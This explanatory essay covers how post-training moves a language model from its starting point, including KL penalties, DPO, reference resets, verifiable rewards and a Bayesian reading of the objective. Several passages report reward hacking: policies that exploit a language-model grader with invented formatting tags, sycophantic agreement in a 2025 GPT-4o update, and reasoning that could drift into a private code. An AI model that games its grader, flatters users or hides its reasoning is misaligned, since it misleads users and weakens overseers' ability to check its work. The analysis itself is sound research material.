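# Tying how far post-training moves a language model to the strength of the feedback

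## Background: how feedback changes a pretrained model

Post-training is the stage after pretraining, when developers take a language model that can continue a text and use examples and judgments to turn it into one that answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. Each round of feedback moves the model some distance from where it started. Researchers disagree on whether developers should let it move further when the feedback is strong and keep it closer to its starting point when the feedback is weak. Researchers on nearly all sides use the same few methods and formulas.

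### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. During pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called the *base model*. It has learned a great deal from this text, but it does not tend to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

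Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to respond to prompts. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training the model to predict the next token, but only for tokens in the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose three-step training method ChatGPT later followed. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and judge outputs.

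Demonstrations are laborious to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. People are also bad at rating quality with a number, so the next step collects comparisons. Suppose a user distrusts their sister's fiancé, and she has asked what they think of him. Response A advises telling her about the distrust, kindly and with reasons. Response B advises keeping quiet unless she is in danger. Eight of ten annotators prefer A, so the *vote share*, the fraction preferring A, is 0.8.

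### Rewards as log-odds

A training algorithm needs a number for each response, and votes are not yet numbers of that kind. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is closely related to chess ratings. It gives each response a score r, the reward, and sets the chance that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

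where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Read backwards, the formula makes the reward difference equal to the log-odds of the vote share, ln(P / (1 − P)). Eight votes in ten give a difference of ln 4, about 1.39. Six in ten give 0.41, and an even split gives zero.

Bradley–Terry assumes that all annotators judge quality on one shared scale, with some noise, which is a strong assumption for the fiancé prompt. An eight-to-two vote for A could mean that everybody leans slightly toward A, or that eight people are sure of A and two are equally sure of B. The model assigns the same reward difference in both cases.

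A *reward model* extends these scores to responses that no annotator has seen. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by removing the last layer of the fine-tuned model and training the rest to put out a single number. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−ln σ(r(W) − r(L)),

with W the response the annotator preferred and L the other one. If the ten votes on the fiancé prompt were the only data, the total loss would be lowest exactly where the reward difference equals ln 4. Real data are thinner than that. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, sent just 5% of their queries to five labelers each, in order to estimate how far the labelers agreed. For most prompts in such a dataset the vote share is something the reward model has to infer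 from similar cases.

### The price of distance

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model in training, called the *policy*, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability toward responses with high scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. Without a constraint, the procedure would tend to put all the probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest. This is risky because the reward model was trained mostly on the kind of responses an earlier model wrote, and its scores for other responses may be badly wrong. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from a frozen model, the *reference model*.

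They measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL distance*:

KL(π ‖ ref) = the sum over all responses y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of response y under the policy and ref(y) its probability under the reference model. In words, draw responses from the policy and average the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes them. Say that A and B are the only possible responses, that the reference model splits 50:50 between them, and that the policy splits 80:20. The KL distance is then

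0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With the two models swapped the answer is 0.22, so KL distance is not a distance in the strict sense. The direction matters in practice too. Dropping B altogether would cost the policy only 0.69 nats. Making certain a response to which the reference model gave one chance in a million would cost 13.8. Nobody can sum over every possible response of several hundred tokens, so developers sample from the policy and average the log-ratio over the samples.

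The standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ ref).

The coefficient β is the price per nat, in units of reward, and a high β keeps the policy close. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

opt(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a lecture from his course on post-training, calls it the "reward-tilted reference". The proof takes two lines. With opt(y) defined as above, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and KL distance is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the objective is highest when π and opt coincide.

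By the formula, the odds of response A over response B under the best policy are the odds under the reference model times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). The table shows the results for a 50:50 reference model and rewards that match the vote share exactly.

| β | Eight votes in ten: probability of A | KL distance (nats) | Six votes in ten: probability of A | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.06 | 55% | 0.01 |
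| 1 | 80% | 0.19 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.47 | 69% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.69 | 98% | 0.61 |

The same β can therefore move the policy different distances. With β at 1, the policy reproduces the vote share, so a divided vote moves it about a tenth as far as a lopsided one. With β at 0.1, both votes move the policy almost all the way to A, and the result barely depends on how clear the preference was. How much the standard objective already responds to the consistency of feedback thus depends on β and on the scale of the rewards. After Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1, reward differences were still proportional to log-odds but generally no longer equal to them. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so values of β from different projects are comparable only if their rewards are on comparable scales.

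The formula describes the endpoint that training would reach if it ran to completion with a perfectly flexible model. Actual runs stop elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. Lambert reports that several 2026 training recipes for models that use tools omit the KL penalty.

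### Training on comparisons directly

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is cumbersome, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(opt(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Z is expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and no reward model:

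−ln σ(β ln(π(W)/ref(W)) − β ln(π(L)/ref(L))).

The policy's log-ratio, multiplied by β, replaces the reward. Developers can minimize this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning, without sampling new responses.

Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the update is scaled by a weight, σ(r(L) − r(W)), which is large when the implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order and small when they rank it correctly. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the implied rewards are all zero and every comparison has weight one half. In the fiancé example with β = 1, once the policy has reached 80:20, a vote for A has weight 0.2 and a vote for B has weight 0.8. The eight votes for A then balance the two votes for B, and the policy stops at the same endpoint as in the table. The weights on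 individual examples affect how fast the policy changes at each moment, and the balance among them determines where training ends. Weighting comparisons differently can change the speed, the endpoint or both.

When there are more than two possible responses, the DPO loss doesn't determine the probability of each one, because it depends only on the gap between the preferred response W and the rejected response L. According to Lambert, the probabilities of both often fall during training, with L's falling faster. The lost probability must go to responses that were in no comparison. So β sets the gap on the pairs in the data, but the total distance the policy moves also depends on much else.

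### Base model and reference model

The KL penalty usually keeps a model close to a version that has already been fine-tuned, not to the pretrained model. Ouyang and colleagues penalized distance from the supervised fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues also use that model as the reference when they have it, and otherwise fit a model to the preferred responses in the dataset. Lambert describes the instruction-tuned model as the most common choice and an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as another. In early work, Ziegler and colleagues measured distance from the pretrained model itself for summarization, but from a model fine-tuned on books for continuing stories in a given style.

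Developers penalize the policy's distance from the fine-tuned model, which can differ a good deal from its distance from the base model, and the distances covered in the two training steps do not simply add up. For example, suppose a base model splits 20:80 between answers A and B, the fine-tuned model splits 50:50, and the final policy splits 80:20. Fine-tuning moves the model by 0.22 nats, which the objective does not penalize. Preference training moves it by another 0.19 nats, which the objective does penalize. The final policy is 0.83 nats from the base model, twice the sum of the two steps. If developers train in several rounds and take a new reference model for each, the penalized distance also resets to zero at the start of every round.

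Ouyang and colleagues added a separate term to InstructGPT's objective that rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text, because performance on some public language benchmarks had dropped. This term protects the model's ability to predict such text, but it doesn't limit how far answers to a user's prompt may move from what the base model would have written.

### Overoptimization and value drift

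One worry behind most arguments for keeping the policy close to its starting model is *overoptimization*, which means training against an imperfect reward past the point where true quality starts to fall even though the score keeps rising. Lambert connects it with an incident in April 2025, when an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that overvalue supportive answers can reinforce such behavior. Whether developers can use KL distance to detect that point is an empirical question.

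*Value drift* is a change during training in the stances a model expresses on value-laden questions. If most annotators favor candor about the fiancé, the trained policy may start to recommend candor in family quarrels that the annotators never saw. This can happen without a faulty reward, since the annotators may really hold that view and may be right to. A measured drift is therefore not by itself evidence of damage.

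### What "strong evidence" can mean

The proposal that a model should move further on strong evidence depends on what counts as strong. Evidence could be strong because the judgments are consistent, numerous, or correct, and a dataset can have any of these properties without the others.

Consistency is how far the vote share lies from one half. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and call this quite high. If every comparison were equally contested, this rate would mean a vote of about 84 to 16. Ziegler and colleagues used tasks that were harder to agree on. When they picked the best of four responses themselves, they chose the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

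The amount of feedback is the number of independent judgments about a comparison or similar cases. Eight votes out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 give the same vote share, the same log-odds and, in the formulas above, the same best policy, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence of a preference. If annotators voted by tossing coins, ten of them would give A eight or more votes about once in 18 tries, while 1,000 of them would practically never give it 800.

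Pairwise comparisons can be less independent than they seem. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, so one person reading one prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these into a single dataset as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted within one pass, so they had to keep the comparisons from each prompt together.

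Feedback is right if the response it favors is better by the standard the developers care about, which no number of votes can establish. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, collecting more judgments from the same labelers would have measured their preference more precisely without correcting for the shortcut.

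## The case for one limit on distance, or none

A rule that lets a model move further on stronger feedback depends on an estimate of the feedback's strength. That estimate may be wrong, because neither the number of annotators nor their agreement shows whether they are right. Developers can avoid this problem by ignoring the strength of the feedback when they decide how far the model may move. Some set a single limit for a whole training run. Others set no limit, mostly when training on mathematics and code.

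### One target for a whole run

To make runs easier to compare, Ziegler and colleagues steered some of them to a KL distance chosen in advance. Their controller adjusts β at each update:

error = (KL distance − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15. The relative error is 0.5, the clip cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the policy stays at 15, β doubles after about 35 updates, and the larger penalty pulls the policy back toward the target. At 9 nats the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%.

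The researchers set a target of 6 nats for vividly descriptive stories and 10 for cheerful ones, and kept these targets while varying the number of human comparisons. Cheerful stories got the larger target even though the researchers and the hired labelers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time.

Using one limit for both datasets was defensible because the limit did more than guard against weak feedback. Labelers judged the style of the stories, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. How far a model can move before it loses that coherence has little to do with the number of labels. Extra labels also made little difference to the results. Labelers preferred the model trained on 20,000 comparisons to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for cheerful stories and 53% for descriptive ones. But nobody tried a higher limit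 with the larger dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether more feedback would have justified more distance.

A single limit still lets the policy move further on some prompts than on others, because it applies to the average over prompts. With β at 1, the policy in the earlier table moves 0.19 nats on an eight-to-two vote and 0.02 on a six-to-four vote. In a run with one prompt of each kind, a controller targeting the average of the two, 0.105 nats, would settle at this β and leave both distances unchanged.

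The main attraction of a single limit is simplicity. Developers tune one number and don't have to estimate how reliable the feedback is for each prompt, which would be hard when most prompts have a single vote.

The controller can work badly, though. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which the reward began to drop midway because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, the same algorithm reached a higher reward, but the policy moved much further. The same reward model was used for training and scoring, so the higher reward is weak evidence of better text. According to Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, no longer includes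 the adaptive controller.

### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model eventually holds the policy back even when there is more to learn. With *reference resets*, developers periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The limit then applies to each stage of training separately, so the total distance can keep growing.

In theory, training in stages should have the same effect as lowering β. Each stage multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k stages the factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single stage with a penalty of β/k.

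In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and the policy trained against a separate reward model fitted to the gold model's preferences. With a tuned fixed β, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62% of the time. With resets every 200 steps, it won 78%. Two of the three other models also gained, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and the third stayed level at about 82%.

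No fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β in steps, to β/2, β/3 and so on, helped but still did worse than resetting, although in theory it leads to the same policies. In one comparison, a run with resets and a run with a lower fixed β scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher on the gold model.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Long stages let the policy settle on broad plateaus of the reward, where small changes to the model barely alter the score. Narrow peaks are more likely to be mistakes in the reward model. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which is not how language models choose words. Resets also showed no advantage on a broader set of instructions, where they won 17%, 27% and 49% of comparisons for three model sizes, against 17%, 28% and 53% for an ordinary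 KL penalty. Penalizing steep gradients directly, without a KL penalty, did better than both at every size.

These results support the view that distance from the starting model is the wrong thing to control, but they do not show that the quality of feedback can be ignored. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three reward models of different accuracy, the gradient penalty did best with the weaker ones and resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

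### Why plain training can be enough

A separate argument for a fixed β comes from learning theory. Theorists measure a learner's losses as *regret*, the gap in value between its current policy and the best one, summed over rounds. In standard theory, a learner that can collect more data should raise its estimates for uncertain options so that it tries them, and a learner with a fixed dataset should lower them. The "greedy" approach makes neither adjustment. It fits a reward model to the comparisons so far and computes the best policy for that reward, with the usual KL penalty.

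Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that greedy sampling is enough to keep total regret over T rounds proportional to log T. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best value grows as 1/ε. The proof depends on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability the best policy gives any response is within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. Every candidate policy therefore keeps sampling whatever the reference model samples, so comparisons among those responses provide information about all the candidates.

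The same factor multiplies the bound on regret. The factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so the guarantee becomes very weak for policies that are allowed to move far.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets stronger results by considering only whether the fitted reward ranks the right response first, ignoring errors in the probabilities of the others. By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed bound however long training continues, and with a fixed dataset the expected regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. In a simulation with six possible responses, the regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100.

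In both analyses, β and the reference model stay the same from the first comparison to the last. The early policies are based on only a few comparisons, yet the learner does well without a tighter limit at the start or a looser one later. This is a serious objection to tying distance to the amount of feedback.

The assumptions behind the proofs narrow this case. Both proofs require a reward model that can exactly represent the true preferences, meaning those that generate the votes. If labelers reward copied sentences because copying is easy to check, a model that learns this habit perfectly has zero regret. Kang also assumes that the best response beats every alternative by at least some fixed margin in reward, which excludes prompts where the best two responses split the vote almost evenly. For the simulation, Kang searched for a case with a clear margin and used one in which the closest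 contest would split about 57 to 43. The strongest results thus leave out the most divided votes, where a limit tied to consistency would matter most.

### No limit when a program can check the answer

For many mathematics and coding problems, a program can compare the model's answer with a known solution or run its code against tests. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, uses the result as the reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many developers who train this way set β to zero.

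A program that compares two numbers works equally well on any response. The usual reason for keeping the model close to its starting point, that a learned reward model may misjudge unfamiliar responses, therefore does not apply here. The penalty for moving away also slows training, and earlier research suggests that it acts much like stopping training early.

The target behavior may also be rare in the starting model. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the best policy solves it 96% of the time. If the reference model solves it once in a million tries, the best policy reaches only 2%. The penalty holds the policy back most on the problems where it has the most to learn, even though the check is equally reliable on all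 of them. (In practice a policy would hardly ever sample the one-in-a-million answer, so removing the penalty would not be enough either.)

Several open recipes from 2025 and 2026 have dropped the penalty.

| Recipe | KL penalty to a reference model | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | Dropped | To let the policy move further from the base model | Ackermann and colleagues |
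| GLM-5 | Dropped | To speed up improvement | Lambert |
| TMax, for agents that use a computer terminal | Dropped | A small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward | Lambert |
| Kimi K3 | Dropped, along with the reference model | None reported | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 | Accounts differ | Training stability, if kept | Both |

Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the recipes that keep a penalty, but Lambert lists it among those without one. They may mean different things by "penalty", since developers can also limit how far a policy moves from its own recent versions.

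That kind of restraint is becoming more common. When an agent works through many steps, some of its training samples come from a slightly older version of the policy, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks ran past ten turns. New methods therefore ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. This limits how fast the model changes during training, but not how far it can eventually move from where it started.

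A policy trained without a penalty does not necessarily keep moving away from its starting point. Lambert shows a run with β set to zero in which the KL distance rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. He also cites research in which models trained on their own samples tended to find solutions close to where they started.

### What happens to the reasoning

Models trained this way usually write out a *chain of thought*, or reasoning before the answer, but the check covers only the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) is about how this affects the language of the reasoning. It defines language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. This measure differs from the usual penalty in both its reference point and its direction. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to text that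 people would write.

They prove that training on answers alone puts no upper bound on drift. A model could reason in a private code and still earn the full reward, provided its answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions does bound drift, because the loss also covers the reasoning. The proof shows only that the reward permits unbounded drift, and training may not produce it.

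Another theorem shows that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. The policy with the highest reward puts all its probability on the most likely correct answer, while human language gives every answer some probability. A policy's drift therefore grows without bound as it approaches certainty.

The theorem does not determine how much reward would be lost under a cap, and the loss can be tiny. Suppose people would give the right answer to a question 90% of the time and a particular wrong one 10% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of 0.37 nats. Raising its accuracy to 99.9999% increases the drift to 1.06 nats but the reward by only about 0.001. All of this drift comes from the answers, and the reasoning could stay in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they do not know how steeply reward falls as the cap tightens,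 and that the drift in their proof can lie entirely in the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a human-sounding chain of thought followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. They did not test this theorem, so their conclusion that keeping reasoning readable must harm performance goes further than the evidence.

To study when drift occurs, they trained three small base models on grade-school math problems with either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each combination. They measured readability by showing other models parts of each chain of thought, without the question, and asking them to guess the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, even when they compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

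Qwen already produced many correct answers before training, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when the task requires new behavior. This fits the data, but Qwen is the only easy case among the three models, and it may differ from Llama and Gemma in other ways. No run varied a KL penalty, so the experiments cannot show whether one would have kept the reasoning readable.

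Better evidence of a trade-off comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller recount that a penalty on mixing made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance. That penalty targeted language. A limit on distance from the base model might not have the same effect, since a model can also drift back toward the base model's habits. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes models that reverted to the main language of their pretraining data when reasoning about prompts in other languages, even as their accuracy rose.

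### Is a checked answer simply strong evidence?

People who want to tie distance to the strength of the feedback can reply that their rule recommends letting the policy move freely when a program checks the answers. A program gives the same verdict every time, can check millions of answers and is usually right. On this view, developers who use a KL penalty with learned reward models and drop it for checkable answers already follow a crude version of the rule. Lambert similarly explains the change in practice by saying that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization.

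Ackermann and colleagues' results on grade-school mathematics partly support this reply. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 with two graders: a fixed rule, and a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

| Grader | Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
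|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the fixed rule as grader, dropping the penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model. With the language model as grader, the share of problems the larger policy solved fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty. Policies trained without it learned to exploit the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers used one untuned β for the penalty and ran several seeds only for the smaller model, but the fall is too large to attribute to tuning.

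This is also a problem for the reply. The language model could grade as many answers as the developers wanted, and it was given the correct solution. Its grades would have counted as strong evidence if judged by the amount of feedback. The researchers could see its errors only because they had a second, better grader to compare it with.

Simple programs can also be consistently wrong. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* that earlier analyses treated checking errors as random, and random errors mostly slow training down. Real checkers, such as programs that inspect code without running it, tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. A policy can learn to exploit a repeated mistake, and further checks by the same program will not reveal it.

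Even a perfect check is evidence only about what it checks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists leaks of private information in long chains of thought, and greater vulnerability to prompts designed to get around safeguards, among the risks of this kind of training. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that training on one checkable goal can make the behavior needed for a later goal too rare to sample and reinforce. In such cases, training gets strong feedback on the answer but none on the other behavior that changes. A rule that tied distance to the strength of the feedback would have to let the answers move far while keeping the rest of the model's behavior close to where it began. Neither a single β on the whole response nor removing the penalty can do this.

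## The case for letting distance follow the evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far new evidence should move a belief. It multiplies the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, by the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. It then rescales the products to add up to 1 across all hypotheses, which gives the *posterior*. The stronger the evidence, the further the posterior moves from the prior, with no separate limit on distance.

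*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the standard post-training objective has the form of Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If this is right, developers who use a KL penalty already let distance follow the evidence, as long as the reward measures the evidence correctly.

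### From a penalty to a posterior

Training without a penalty for moving away from the original model pushes the policy toward a single top-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and think it would be a mistake even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A collapsed model also no longer shows its uncertainty by spreading probability over several answers.

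One way to read a reward as evidence starts by assuming that β = 1 and that the reward r is never positive. Then exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can stand for a probability. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

The fiancé example works the same way. If r(A) = ln 0.8 and r(B) = ln 0.2, then exp(r) is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response. Suppose we draw a response from the 50:50 reference model, ask one random annotator whether they prefer it to the alternative, and discard it if they don't. We draw and keep A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, so 80% of the kept responses are A, which matches the best policy at β = 1. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) for A is 0.8 to the tenth power, the chance that ten random annotators in a row all prefer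 it. A passes this test about 11% of the time and B about once in ten million.

The identity that yields the best policy also shows why this holds for any β. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives it by rearranging the objective, which as one sum over responses is

sum of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

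−β × sum of π(y) × ln(π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))).

The denominator is now prior times likelihood. These products add up to Z, so each one equals Z times the posterior probability of y. Taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ posterior).

Maximizing the objective therefore means getting as close as possible to the posterior, which is a single aim rather than a compromise between two. Statisticians call this way of approximating a posterior *variational inference*.

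Three policies for the fiancé prompt, with β = 1, show what the rearrangement means in numbers.

| Policy (A:B) | Expected reward | KL distance from reference | Objective | Divergence from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.22 |
| 80:20 | −0.50 | 0.19 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 100:0 | −0.22 | 0.69 | −0.92 | 0.22 |

Ignoring the vote and following it all the way score equally badly.

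Korbak and colleagues see the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to get a model close to it, two decisions that developers tend to make together. A run can fail because developers specified the posterior badly or because training didn't reach it. How far a model *should* move depends only on the posterior.

### What the objective counts

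With rewards that match the vote share, the formula for the best policy's odds becomes

final odds = reference odds × (vote odds)^(1/β),

or, in the logarithmic form that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses, the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.

From a 50:50 start, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the final odds from 4:1 to about a million to one on an 80% vote, and from 1.5:1 to 58:1 on a 60% vote. A small β can also override the reference model's preference. If the reference model favored B by 9:1, an 80% vote for A would leave B ahead by 9:4 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 even a 60% vote would put A ahead by more than 6:1.

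Some loss of variety under a small β is thus part of the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues this for common settings, including those where several correct answers earn the same reward. The formula then preserves their original proportions, so if one correct answer was nine times as likely as another under the reference model, it stays nine times as likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real models cannot match the posterior exactly. When β is small, a slightly higher share of valid answers outweighs any loss of resemblance to the starting model, and the easiest way to raise that share is to repeat a few safe answers.

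Because the formula ignores the number of votes, it can move the policy further on weaker evidence. Suppose that before seeing any votes, we consider every vote share in the population equally likely. If eight of ten votes then favor A, the probability that most people prefer A is 97%. If 600 of 1,000 votes favor A, it is practically certain that most people do. Yet at every β, the standard objective moves the policy further in the first case.

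In the extreme case of a single vote, the vote share is 100%, so the log-odds are infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that a policy fitted to such a vote overfits whatever the value of β. If vote shares are taken at face value, the policy moves furthest where there is the least evidence. A reward model reduces this problem by pooling similar prompts, and developers can also smooth small vote counts toward one half.

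Another remedy changes the reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes *identity preference optimization*, or IPO, which uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward instead of the log-odds. With two responses, the reward difference is the vote share minus one half, so it cannot exceed one half. The table gives the final odds from a 50:50 start.

| Vote for A | Log-odds reward, β = 1 | Log-odds reward, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
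|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1.5:1 | 58:1 | 2.7:1 |
| 8 of 10 | 4:1 | about 1,000,000:1 | 20:1 |
| 10 of 10 | no limit | no limit | 148:1 |
| 1 of 1 | no limit | no limit | 148:1 |

The two rewards are on different scales, so the same β means different things in the last two columns. The important difference is that IPO limits how far the policy moves. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's loss discourages the policy's log-ratios from straying far from the reference model's, while a policy trained with DPO can end up always giving the same response. But IPO's loss doesn't depend on the number of votes either, so one vote moves the policy as far as a thousand unanimous ones.

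### What "in proportion to the evidence" could mean

Under Bayes' rule, the shift in log-odds is proportional to the evidence. If two independent groups of annotators each supply evidence worth 4:1, the odds move from 50:50 to 16:1, and the shift in log-odds is twice what one group would produce. This describes where the model should end up after training. People who want distance to follow the evidence could also mean a KL budget or the speed of learning, and these lead to different rules.

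KL distance grows with the square of the evidence when updates are small. The KL distance from the reference model to the posterior is the posterior's expected reward divided by β, minus ln Z. Write m for the average reward of the reference model's responses and V for the variance of those rewards. If rewards vary little compared with β, the expected reward is about m + V/β, and ln Z is about m/β + V/(2β²). Subtracting gives

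KL distance ≈ V / (2β²).

Doubling every reward difference multiplies V by four, so the KL distance quadruples and its square root doubles. For a six-to-four vote at β = 1, the formula gives 0.021 nats, and the exact figure is 0.020. Doubling the log-odds raises the policy's probability of A to 69% and the KL distance to 0.076 nats, a little under four times as far. If a developer doubled the KL budget whenever the evidence doubled, the shift in log-odds would grow by only about 41%, whereas under Bayes' rule it would double.

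The relation breaks down for large updates. A policy that starts at 50:50 between two responses can move at most 0.69 nats in KL distance, however strong the evidence. Past a certain point, more votes still raise the log-odds but add almost nothing to the distance.

The formula may also explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL distance throughout training. Under the approximation, reward rises by V/β and the square root of KL distance is √(V/2)/β, so their ratio does not depend on β. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve, this holds exactly for updates of any size. But the formula describes the best policies for different values of β, not successive stages of one run, so it explains the pattern only if training passes close to those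 policies.

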